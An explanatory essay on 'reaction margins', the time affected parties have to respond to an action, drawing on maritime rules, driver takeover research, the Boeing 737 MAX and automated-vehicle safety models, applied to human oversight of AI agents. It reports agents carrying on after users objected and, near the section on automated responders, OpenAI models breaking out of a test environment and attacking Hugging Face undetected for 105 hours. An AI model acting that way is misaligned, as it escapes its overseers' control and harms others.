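# Leaving others time to react: reaction margins as a design goal for AI actions

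## What a reaction margin is

A self-driving car changes lanes on a motorway. It keeps to the speed limit, crosses a broken line and hits nobody, which is all its planning software requires of the manoeuvre. It ends up 20 metres ahead of a faster car, whose driver had no warning. That driver must brake within about a second and a half to prevent a crash but needs nearly two seconds to react, so the cars collide.

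The *reaction margin* of an action is the time another party has to respond to it, minus the time that party needs:

reaction margin = available time − required time

The margin is negative when a response would come too late, as the driver's would here. The party who must respond is the *affected party*.

"Reaction margin" is a working term. No single literature uses it, and the evidence comes from separate fields, among them navigation at sea, fire safety, vehicle control, financial markets and software operations. The closest term comes from nuclear engineering. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used "time margin" in its 2007 report on operators' manual actions during plant fires, and Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* shows the same quantity on a timeline. The subtraction carries over from one field to another, but the numbers mostly don't,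 because a control-room crew with written procedures and regular drills is a poor model of a driver or an office worker reading notifications.

### Available time and required time

Available time runs from the moment the action, or a warning of it, becomes visible to the affected party until the last moment at which a response can still change the outcome. It may start well after the action has begun, and a log entry that nobody receives does not start it. The NRC's later guidance on plant fires also measures available time from the point at which the cues reach the operator, and assumes that operators who get no cue will not respond. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, sets the end of the available time at the point where completing the task would no longer do any good.

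Required time has five steps. The affected party must notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the action must take effect. *Response time* runs from the first visible sign to the start of the action, so it covers the first three steps.

Estimates of required time tend to focus on the part that an observer can watch. Purser (2003), in *ASET And RSET*, describes this in fire safety design, where engineers compare the time people need to escape with the time before smoke and heat overcome them. Engineers give most of their attention to walking time, although the time before people start to move is often longer. Similarly, someone who must stop a piece of software needs only a second to press "cancel" but may need half an hour to work out whether to press it.

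A margin is negative when the required time exceeds the available time. In that case, under the NRC's guidance, analysts set the probability of human failure to 1.0 or leave the action out of the risk model. The same treatment seems right for a human reviewer of an AI system. A reviewer with a negative margin adds no protection, so a safety argument should not count that reviewer as a safeguard.

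### A car and a deletion, with numbers

In this illustrative example, the car behind travels at 30 metres per second and the merging car at 22, so the gap closes at 8 metres per second. A 20-metre gap would close in 2.5 seconds, which is the *time to collision*, the gap divided by its closing speed. The driver behind cannot use all of that time, because slowing to the merging car's speed at 4 metres per second squared uses up 8 metres of the gap. The brakes must therefore take effect while at least 8 metres remain, which leaves 12 metres, or 1.5 seconds, of available time.

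Suppose the driver needs 1.5 seconds to get a foot on the pedal and the brakes need another 0.3 to bite. The required time is 1.8 seconds and the margin is −0.3. The cars meet at a relative speed of about 16 kilometres per hour. (The braking room has already come off the available time, so it must not go into the required time as well.)

Now suppose a software agent cleans up a company's storage. Its permissions let it delete snapshots, which are saved copies of data, once they are 90 days old. At 17:50 it posts a notice that it will delete 400 of them at 18:00. One team still depends on some of these. The person responsible takes 25 minutes to see the notice, 10 to work out whose data it concerns, 5 to decide and 1 to cancel, and the scheduler takes 1 more to process the cancellation. Stopping the deletion therefore takes 42 minutes, but the notice allows only 10.

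| What the agent does | Available time | Required time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at 17:50, deletion at 18:00 | 10 min | 42 min | −32 min |
| Acts later: deletion at 19:00 | 70 min | 42 min | +28 min |
| Acts more slowly: ten batches, ten minutes apart, from 18:00 | 10 min for the first batch, 100 for the last | 42 min | −32 min for the first batch, +58 for the last |
| Warns earlier: notice at 17:00 | 60 min | 42 min | +18 min |
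| Makes it reversible: snapshots stay recoverable for seven days | 7 days 10 min | 42 min plus an hour to restore | about 6 days 22 hours |

Delaying an action increases the margin only if the notice isn't delayed too. If the deletion moves to 19:00 and the notice to 18:50, the margin is unchanged. Deleting in batches saves only some of the data, because four batches, or 160 snapshots, are gone by the time the cancellation takes effect at 18:32.

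Reversibility gives by far the largest margin, but the team still goes without its data until someone restores it, and undoing an action can take more work with every hour that passes. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that picks a software component to build on and then writes the code and tests around it. By the time a developer looks, several pieces of work depend on the choice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the related point that an early step nobody can undo limits which corrections remain possible for everything after it.

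The car has similar remedies. It can let the faster car pass and take a 40-metre gap in front of the next car, which is closing at the same speed, for a margin of 2.2 seconds. It can indicate two seconds before it moves, which gives 1.7 seconds. Or it can make the change gentler by speeding up to 26 metres per second before it merges, which halves the closing speed and gives 2.7 seconds. Reversibility helps least here, because the car can return to its old lane only while there is still room, and nobody can undo a collision once it happens.

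All of these measures are single numbers, but the required time and the available time both vary. The NRC's 2007 report distinguishes a *feasible* action, which a crew can complete in the time available, from a *reliable* one, which different crews can complete repeatedly under varying conditions. A reliable action needs extra time for problems such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, or a slip that someone has to correct. Chang's method treats both times as distributions and calculates the probability that the required time exceeds the available time. For longer tasks, Chang suggests, as a reasonable bound, that the slowest crews (the 95th percentile) take twice as long as the median.

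If the time people need to react to the deletion varied that much, and followed the lognormal distribution that best fits the operator data, about one person in five would need more than 60 minutes. The earlier notice would fail that often, even though its calculated margin of +18 looks comfortable. People who are not trained operators probably vary more.

### Actions that are nominally permitted

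An action is *nominally permitted* when the rules that apply to it limit what the actor may do, but not how fast or with what warning. The storage agent's permission, for example, specifies only a type of object and a minimum age, so it allows the agent to delete one snapshot a day with a week's notice or 400 in a second with no notice. Access rights, spending limits and lists of approved commands usually omit speed and warning too, because a computer can then check them at the moment of the request without information about who else will have to react.

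Requiring a positive reaction margin still allows actions that make others react, for example by braking, or by reading a notice and objecting to it, as long as they have time to do so. A stricter rule would forbid any action that makes others react. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider that rule for driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and reject it, because a car following it could change lanes only where every other driver could carry on undisturbed, and would block the road in dense traffic. They instead formalize a weaker rule mathematically, "Do not cut-in recklessly", which is similar to requiring a positive reaction margin.

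Some reported failures of AI agents left people too little time to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 60 of 695 reported agent failures as "no timely intervention", meaning that the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. Agents work through a sequence of steps, so there could have been a window for stopping them, but it closed before anyone could use it. These cases make up about 9 per cent of the reported failures, which doesn't show how common such actions are among everything agents do. The category is also defined only by timing, so it doesn't show how many of the 60 cases involved permitted actions.

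### A rule that does state the duty

When two vessels risk colliding, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) often require one to keep out of the way (the give-way vessel) and the other to hold its course and speed (the stand-on vessel). Unlike an ordinary right-of-way rule, the COLREGs also cover the timing and visibility of a vessel's maneuvers.

The COLREGs also specify how the give-way vessel must act. Rule 8, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires action to avoid a collision to be "positive, made in ample time". Any change of course or speed must be large enough to be "readily apparent" to another vessel watching by eye or by radar. These requirements apply only "if the circumstances of the case admit", wording that also appears in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules*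 (2026). Rule 16 adds that the give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action".

"Ample time" refers to how long the other crew has to respond. That time begins only when the turn is "readily apparent", because the crew can't respond to a turn it can't detect. Under Rule 8, ships should also avoid a succession of small alterations, which complicates the advice to act slowly. If a ship turns two degrees at a time, the officer on the other ship may take minutes to realise that it is turning. Slowness adds to the margin only if the early part of the action is visible. The same problem arises when an AI agent deletes files in batches too small to trigger an alert.

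Rule 8 also requires a vessel to slow down or stop if necessary to "allow more time to assess the situation".

Rule 17 covers the affected party, the stand-on vessel, whose duties change as time runs out. At first it must keep its course and speed, which lets the other crew plan around it. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre on its own. When the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help avoid it. A late manoeuvre by the give-way vessel therefore leaves the stand-on crew with less time and unsure whether they should act yet. The give-way vessel keeps its duty throughout, so the other crew's chance of saving itself does not excuse leaving it so little time.

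The COLREGs give no figure for "ample" and leave it to the judgment of seamen. This works among people who share training and an idea of good practice, but someone programming a machine has to choose a number or a procedure for finding one.

### What the margin is easily confused with

A reaction margin is different from the acting system's own reaction time, and improving the system's reaction time can leave others less time to react. A car that detects an obstacle in a tenth of a second and brakes as hard as it can gives the driver behind less warning than a driver who reacts more slowly would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a robotic car usually responds faster than a human and can brake more effectively, and they allow separate parameters for robotic cars and humans. A planner that judged every gap by its own abilities would repeatedly cut in too close in front of human drivers.

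The actor's own safety margin also doesn't determine whether others have time to react. The merging car had an empty road ahead and, by its own calculations, was in no danger from the front, and the storage agent faced no risk itself.

An action can have permission or a reaction margin without having both. For example, an agent with no authority to delete anything might announce a deletion a month ahead. That would leave an ample margin, but the deletion would still be unauthorised.

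Having a way to stop a system is also different from having time to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with the agent unable to tamper with the mechanism. A stop button can meet that definition and still be useless against a deletion that finishes in a second. More time, in turn, does not help when the way of stopping the agent fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts a further 42 failures in which an attempt to step in did not work, most often because the agent carried on after the user had objected.

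### Who the affected parties are

An affected party can be a person, such as a driver, a trader or the reviewer of an agent's plan. It can also be a machine, such as another vehicle's control system, a trading program or a server handling a sudden change. Machines can often react much faster than people, but many pass hard cases to a person, and the time required is then however long that person needs.

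Most actions affect several parties, each with a separate margin. The storage agent's notice may reach an engineer on duty immediately but not reach a colleague on leave until next week. An average of their two margins would be meaningless. If each party could lose something different, and only that party can prevent the loss, the smallest margin is the one to design for. If any one of them could stop the whole action, the largest margin is enough, provided the person who has it knows enough to object on the others' behalf.

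Required time also depends on what else the affected party is handling. The NRC's guidance treats an operator action as infeasible if it needs more people than the crew can spare, however much time is available. A reviewer with one plan to read may have a positive margin, but if the same reviewer receives thirty plans with the same deadline, most of the margins turn negative, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

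## How much time people and systems need

In the lane-change example, the driver behind needed 1.5 seconds to get a foot on the brake pedal. Another driver might need one second, or four, so whoever plans the lane change has to decide how slow a driver to allow for.

The distribution is also lopsided, since hardly anyone responds in much less than half a second but some people take several times longer than usual. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking back control from an automated car. They conclude that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, and that a system designed for the average driver may leave slower drivers too little time.

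Three of the experiments they list give an idea of how long the slowest takeovers take. Takeover time here runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The means are published values, and the other columns assume a lognormal distribution with each experiment's mean and standard deviation.

| Drivers and situation | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
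|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, watching a video, urgent, visual and vibrating alert | 1.9 s | 1.7 s | 3.4 s | 4.5 s |
| Young, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.5 s | 3.3 s | 5.7 s | 7.1 s |
| Older, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 4.3 s | 4.0 s | 7.8 s | 10.3 s |

If a designer allows the older readers 4.3 seconds, their mean response time, about 42 per cent of them will be late. Seven seconds, a common allowance in experiments, is too short for about one in twelve, and ten seconds is too short for about one in eighty. Raising the allowance from the median to the 95th percentile adds 3.8 seconds and gives another 45 drivers in every hundred enough time, while a further 2.5 seconds helps only four more.

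The right percentile depends on how bad a late response is, how often the situation comes up, and whether there is a backup when someone responds late. If a fleet's cars made 1,000 such requests a day, a margin set at the 95th percentile would leave about 50 drivers a day without enough time. That might be acceptable if the car then stops by itself, but clearly not if it drives on into an obstacle.

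Researchers also know least about the far tail. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of which had only about 20 participants. Nobody can observe a 99th percentile in 20 people, so the last column of the table depends heavily on the assumed curve. A curve fitted only to people who responded also leaves out those who never do. In an experiment by the German vehicle-testing company DEKRA, drivers with clear instructions had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, but four people never tried to take over.

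Measured times also show how long people took, which may be longer than they needed. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds available. With four more seconds available, drivers took 1.9 seconds longer. The extra time may have helped them, since other research that Zhang and colleagues cite links longer warnings to better takeovers as well as slower ones. But the time required depends partly on the time available, and an extra second of warning may add only about half a second to the time left over.

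A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as drivers get more time than they need to take over, then get worse when that time becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm.

### When a driver's clock starts

*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that constant values for driver response time fail outside the laboratory. Traffic researchers long treated response time as a property of the driver, and an influential paper from 2000 gave values of about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected ones such as a lead car's brake lights, and 1.5 for surprises such as something suddenly entering the road. But in experiments where a car ahead braked, average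 response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars explained 88 per cent of that variation.

It is also often unclear when reaction time starts. Suppose a car on a side road fails to give way. The driver on the main road could see it long before there was any danger, but had no reason to brake until it failed to slow down. The starting point is also unclear with brake lights, which surprise the driver behind on an empty motorway but are expected at the back of a visible queue.

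Engström and colleagues, who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Their model represents a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, which they shorten to NIEON. An analyst marks two moments on a recording: the first surprising evidence, and the point at which the danger has become plain. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts

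response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is plain at once, the average attentive driver responds in 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become plain, the driver responds 1.57 seconds after the first sign. (These times include moving the foot and the lag before the car starts to slow.)

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much acting gradually delays the affected driver's response. If a manoeuvre takes a second longer to develop and the driver gains a full second of available time, the driver also responds 0.47 seconds later, so only about half of the extra second adds to the margin.

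The data come from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 Americans in their everyday driving, some for up to a year. Engström and colleagues examined 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They removed five in which the driver never responded, fourteen in which the driver had looked away, one with a drowsy driver and four for technical reasons, which left only 36. In these events, ramp-up time has a correlation of 0.55 with response time, so it explains about 30 per cent of the variation in response time. The model was better at predicting average response times, accounting for 62 per cent of the variation between four simulator studies that were not used to fit it. Its largest error was for a study in which drivers took 3.16 seconds on average and the model predicted 2.36.

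Excluding inattentive drivers suits the model's purpose of checking whether a self-driving car avoids collisions at least as well as a careful human would, but it makes the model a poor guide to how much time the car should leave other people. No real driver is attentive all the time, and in nearly a quarter of the 60 events the driver had looked away. Crashes and near-crashes over-represent inattentive drivers, but those drivers also most need the margin.

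NIEON models only when a driver responds. Its successor, ReD ("reference driver"), which Waymo introduced in June 2026, also simulates how the driver brakes or swerves (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ReD. The simulated driver predicts what other vehicles will do, assuming at first that they will follow the rules of the road. Surprise builds up when they don't, and once it passes a threshold the driver makes a new plan. The model also includes physical limits, such as the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between pedals and an inability to see that a distant car is closing slowly. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human data in two kinds of conflict, then ran it with the same settings on a third. A model of the whole manoeuvre is closer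 to what a designer needs, because required time lasts until the response takes effect, but this one still represents a careful and competent driver.

### Taking back control from automation

Drivers need more time to react when the car has been driving itself. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took back control more slowly if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, had not had to take over earlier in the experiment, or got no audible or vibrating alert. They found no consistent effect of age. The mean and standard deviation of takeover times also rose together, so whatever slows the average driver also tends to produce more very slow takeovers.

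*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets times for this handover. It covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's input at up to 130 kilometres per hour on motorway-like roads. When the driver must take over again, the car issues a "transition demand" and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure.

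At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while braking to a stop at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it, which means at least 520 metres ahead if it holds its speed until it brakes.

So the ten seconds don't have to be enough for every driver. One who needs fifteen ends up in a stationary car, which is dangerous on a motorway but far less dangerous than a moving car that nobody controls.

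The regulation also tries to prevent the slowest driver responses. The car must detect at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Videos and games on the car's own screens must switch off as soon as a demand begins. For the drivers of other cars, the United Nations rules use a fixed time. In an ordinary lane change, they allow an approaching driver roughly 1.4 seconds from the first visible sideways movement before counting on any braking.

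The time a driver needs to take over from an automated car depends more on thinking than on getting hands back on the wheel. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, put 89 people in a moving simulator, where they did a visually demanding task while the car followed another vehicle. After two easy takeovers, the vehicle ahead swerved out at the last moment to reveal a broken-down car, while passing traffic blocked the other lane. Without intervention, the participants would have hit the obstacle in 4.9 to 6.6 seconds. Zeeb and colleagues had sorted them into low, medium and high risk by how they divided their gaze between the road and the task. All three groups were physically ready to intervene equally fast, but the high-risk drivers reacted late and more often did the wrong thing.

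Another simulator study found the same gap after the takeover. According to a summary by the AI company TinyFish, the study tested 79 drivers, and those who had been reading or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel as fast as those who had been watching the road. They then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. That is a small error in a lane more than three metres wide, but measuring only the time drivers took to touch the wheel would have missed it.

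The UN regulation partly allows for this difference. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, the system hands back control only after confirming that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned towards the driving task. A driver who steers or brakes firmly enough overrides the system without that check.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much time designers should add for recovery by taking the total allowances that about ten studies had recommended and subtracting the average takeover times. This left a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, against a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. TinyFish cites their review for the claim that people need a further two to three times the takeover time before outcomes become acceptable, but the ratio is based on researchers' recommendations, not measurements of recovery. A study that compared buffers of 3, 4,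 5 and 6 seconds found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met its target for collisions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a safety case depends on an optimistic response time. The plane had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down for about ten seconds and start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

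Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement at once, pull back on the control column and use the trim switches to relieve the load. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the tail's trim motor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted these assumptions. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

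On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the faulty sensor set off several warnings as well as MCAS. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain repeatedly trimmed it back up but never cut the power to the trim motor, and the flight manuals did not explain how MCAS worked. After he handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, the aircraft dived into the sea and all 189 people on board died. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft a day earlier, but that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually cut the power and landed safely.

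The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, knew about the first accident and cut the power to the trim motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The crew had noticed the problem, understood it, decided what to do and acted, but their action now needed more time to take effect than they had left.

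In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing had tested those responses in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement or the other alerts that failure would trigger. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, rather than the several seemingly unrelated ones the accident crews faced. The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included having Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and having other manufacturers do the same wherever they had assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly. The NTSB also called for better ways to validate such assumptions, with help from human-factors experts, and for cockpit systems that help pilots tell which failure matters most.

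When two airliners come too close, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS gives the pilots spoken instructions, such as "climb, climb". Its designers assumed that pilots start to manoeuvre five seconds after the first instruction and two and a half seconds after a change to it. The guidance behind the MAX allowed four seconds for pilots to recognise an unexplained fault and respond to it. If the two allowances had to differ, the one for the fault should have been longer, because pilots practise the TCAS response and don't need to work out what has gone wrong.

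### Why supervisors slow down

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a general form of the problem as an "irony of automation". The more a machine handles, the less practice its operator gets, and the rare cases left to the operator are the hard ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise their position in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as "oversight degrades the overseer", and argue that people who oversee AI agents now face the same problem.

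Overseers need more time to react when they have stopped paying close attention or lost track of the agent's work. An overseer who has approved a long run of harmless requests stops reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and so notices a bad one later or not at all. An overseer who has only been watching must reconstruct what the agent has done and why before deciding anything. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who became so distant from the code they were reviewing that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems.

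Skill declines more slowly. TinyFish reports an observational study at four endoscopy centres, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. After the centres started using AI assistance regularly, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Other things may also have changed at the centres, so the study can't establish that AI caused the decline. If it did, giving doctors more time to answer would not help much, because a person who has lost the skill to recognise a fault may not find it however long they have.

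When reviewers lose attention, their response times can also look better than they are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. A designer who took the shorter reviews as evidence that reviewers needed less time would be misreading a sign of inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and developers' accounts of their own experience. They don't estimate how many seconds or minutes supervision adds. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing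 too fast for people to form good habits. The first reply seems stronger, because following a plan as an agent carries it out is harder than judging a page of results, however familiar the tool becomes.

Some of the remedies they list should shorten the slow tail directly. Organisations can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant known errors in an agent's output and record who catches them, which would give an employer something close to a measured distribution for its own reviewers. (Queues, which can use up a reviewer's time before a review even begins, belong with the discussion of AI agents.)

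### What automated responders need

Machines can respond far faster than people. The UN regulation requires an automated car to avoid a vehicle that cuts in after 0.72 seconds of visible sideways movement, and allows 0.35 seconds beyond the time needed for braking. Many automated responders are much slower because their designers built in a delay.

The first wait is the polling interval, the time between one check and the next. A fault that begins just after a check goes undetected until the next one. The second is the alert threshold, the amount of evidence the system needs before it acts. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, can check whether a program is responding. By default it checks every 10 seconds and restarts the program after three failures in a row. A program that stops responding therefore stays broken for 20 to 30 seconds, plus about a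 second for the last check to time out, before the restart begins. If someone were installing a faulty update on one more server every five seconds, another four to six servers would have it by then.

The last step is failover, in which a spare machine starts, loads its data and begins to receive traffic. This can take under a second if the spare is already running and up to date, or many minutes if it has to copy a large database first. Failover time also has a distribution with a slow tail, because restarts sometimes fail and a spare that has been idle for months may have an unnoticed fault.

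Designers could speed all of this up by checking more often and acting on the first failure, but then a brief network delay would trigger a needless restart. Drivers face the same trade-off in Engström and colleagues' model, where a low threshold for surprise makes them respond quickly but overreact more often.

A badly set alert threshold can affect reaction time more than everything else. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to TinyFish, security tools detected signs of the intrusion but rated them as minor and alerted nobody. About 105 hours and 17,600 actions passed from the models' first commands with full system privileges outside the test environment until the response team cut off their access.

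## Margins written as distances and times: vehicles and robots

A car's sensors can measure the gap to another car and how fast it is closing, but not how quickly the other driver will react. Rules for automated vehicles therefore use an assumed response time and braking strength to set the distance the car must keep.

One of the most detailed conversions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company. It translates the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, into formulas that a computer can check. The researchers wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car was a thousand times safer, its maker would have to drive it for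 about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

### The safe following distance

When two cars drive in the same lane, the rear car must stay far enough back to avoid a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. This distance depends on six quantities. The values here are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
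| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car while it is still responding | 2 m/s² |
| b | Weakest braking of the rear car once it has responded | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The derivation adds up what each car does in the worst case:

1. The front car brakes at B until it stops, which takes u²/(2B), or about 56 metres.
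2. The rear car doesn't react for ρ seconds and happens to be accelerating. It covers vρ + ½aρ², or 31 metres, and reaches a speed of v + aρ, or 32 metres per second.
3. The rear car then brakes, but only at b. It needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b), or 128 metres, to stop.

The rear car covers 159 metres in total and the front car 56, so the rear car must start about 103 metres behind:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

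If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The calculation compares only the places where the cars stop, but this also rules out a collision on the way. Because b is smaller than B, once the two cars reach the same speed, the rear car is faster from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

With a response time of 0.2 seconds, which a computer might manage, the safe distance falls to about 65 metres. Even a car that responded instantly would need 56 metres, because the formula assumes that the front car can brake twice as hard. In this example, that assumption accounts for more of the distance than the response time does.

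The same formula can give a reaction margin. At 103 metres, the rear car can start braking up to one second after the front car and still stop in time. If its computer needs 0.2 seconds to start braking, its margin is 0.8 seconds.

### The proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the *proper response*. During the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than B.

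Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds like this never hits the car in front. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can reach zero. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car makes the proper response at once, and the safe distance is by definition long enough for that response to prevent a collision. The car keeps responding until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, in which case it waits for a safe gap. Either way, the car reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

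Because of this, the planning software only has to check the current gap, not simulate everything that could follow from an action. By a similar argument, no two cars on a road with several lanes collide if every car makes the proper response.

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B, that the rear car can always brake at b, and that the sensors are right. It can't show how often those assumptions fail on a real road.

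### A human driver behind a quick machine

RSS allows robotic cars their own values for response time and braking. If a car responds in 0.2 seconds and can always brake at 8 metres per second squared, its safe distance at 30 metres per second is less than 8 metres, which it covers in about a quarter of a second.

Now put a human driver 60 metres behind it, the familiar two-second gap. The car at the front brakes as hard as it can, so the machine has to do the same, and it stops within 56 metres of touching the brakes. The human takes one second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so needs about 143 metres but has only 116. The human hits the machine at about 52 kilometres per hour. (A driver who braked at 6 would stop with 11 metres to spare.)

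If the machine had instead kept the 65 metres calculated earlier, it could have braked at 4 metres per second squared itself, and the same driver would have stopped 30 metres short of it. The extra room is for the driver behind, since the machine doesn't need it for its own safety.

Under RSS the human is responsible for this crash, because they followed at 60 metres when the formula required 103. RSS places almost no duty on a front car towards the one behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider making a front car speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, but point out that it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. Requiring the front car to leave a longer gap ahead would avoid this conflict, because it would only ever make the car drop back.

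UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, does include a general duty of this kind in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Their acceleration and braking must "remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic", unless safety requires harder braking. A system that follows too closely could rely on that exception every time it brakes hard, so the duty protects the driver behind only if the system must also keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead.

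### The lane-change clause in UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 is much more specific about lane changes. As first published, its paragraph 6.2.4 allows a car to start a lane change only if this won't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably, and then defines "unmanageably" with three numbers:

- The approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.
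- Its braking starts 0.4 or 1.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins.
- The gap must never fall below the distance that the car changing lanes covers in one second.

The manoeuvre begins when a front tyre crosses the lane marking. The shorter time applies if the car had already been moving sideways for at least a second with the full width of the approaching vehicle in its sensors' view. The approaching driver then had that second to notice the movement, so both versions give the roughly 1.4 seconds of visible warning mentioned earlier. (Strictly, the condition is that the system can see the other vehicle. The regulation takes for granted that its driver can see the system's car too.)

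Write c for the closing speed and w for the speed of the car changing lanes. The gap it needs when it crosses the line is

gap = c × response time + c²/(2 × 3) + w × 1 second

For a car at 90 kilometres per hour with another approaching at 130, c is 11.1 metres per second and w is 25.

| Part of the gap | Braking starts after 0.4 s | Braking starts after 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Lost before the approaching car brakes | 4 m | 16 m |
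| Lost while it brakes | 21 m | 21 m |
| One-second gap that must remain | 25 m | 25 m |
| Total | 50 m | 61 m |

The merging car in the first section's example would have broken this rule. It was travelling at 22 metres per second with a car approaching at 30, so it needed a gap of at least 36 metres but had 20.

The one-second gap also gives drivers who react slowly some extra time. In the 90-against-130 case, the 25 metres would take another 2.25 seconds to close. A driver braking at 3 metres per second squared could therefore start as late as 3.6 seconds after the first sideways movement and still avoid a collision.

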